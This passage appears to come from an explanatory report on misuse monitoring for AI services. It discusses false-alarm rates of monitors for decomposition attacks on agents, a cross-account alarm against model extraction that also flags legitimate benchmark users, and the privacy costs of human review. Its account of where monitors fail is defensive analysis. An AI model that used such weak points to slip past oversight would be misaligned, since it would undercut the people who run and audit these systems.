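False alarms are harder to reduce. If 100 of a service's 100,000 conversations are decomposition attacks, a monitor with a recall of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 10% would catch about 96 of them but also flag 9,990 harmless conversations. Only about one flag in 105 would be correct, so stopping the agent at every flag would be very disruptive. A false-positive limit of 2% would still mean about 2,000 false alarms, and most of the main monitors could not meet it with Gemma because they gave too many harmless trajectories the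 highest scores.

Monitors that look across accounts make similar mistakes about whole groups. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tests an alarm meant to detect groups of accounts that collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. Legitimate groups running a standard mathematics test set off the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as real copying campaigns did. The alarm had learned to detect unusual concentration on one topic, which both kinds of group show. The paper recommends treating the alarm as "a pointer for review, not a verdict".

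Human review protects users from automated mistakes, but it means a person may read their conversations. Anthropic's summaries reduce how much staff have to read, and the company applies the same access controls to the summaries as to the original text. But the software still processes everything, and a report on months of someone's work may reveal more about them than any single message. The record of 30 requests that Brown and colleagues propose is much smaller, but it contains the requests that looked most suspicious. For a harmless user, these could include questions about an illness or a legal problem.
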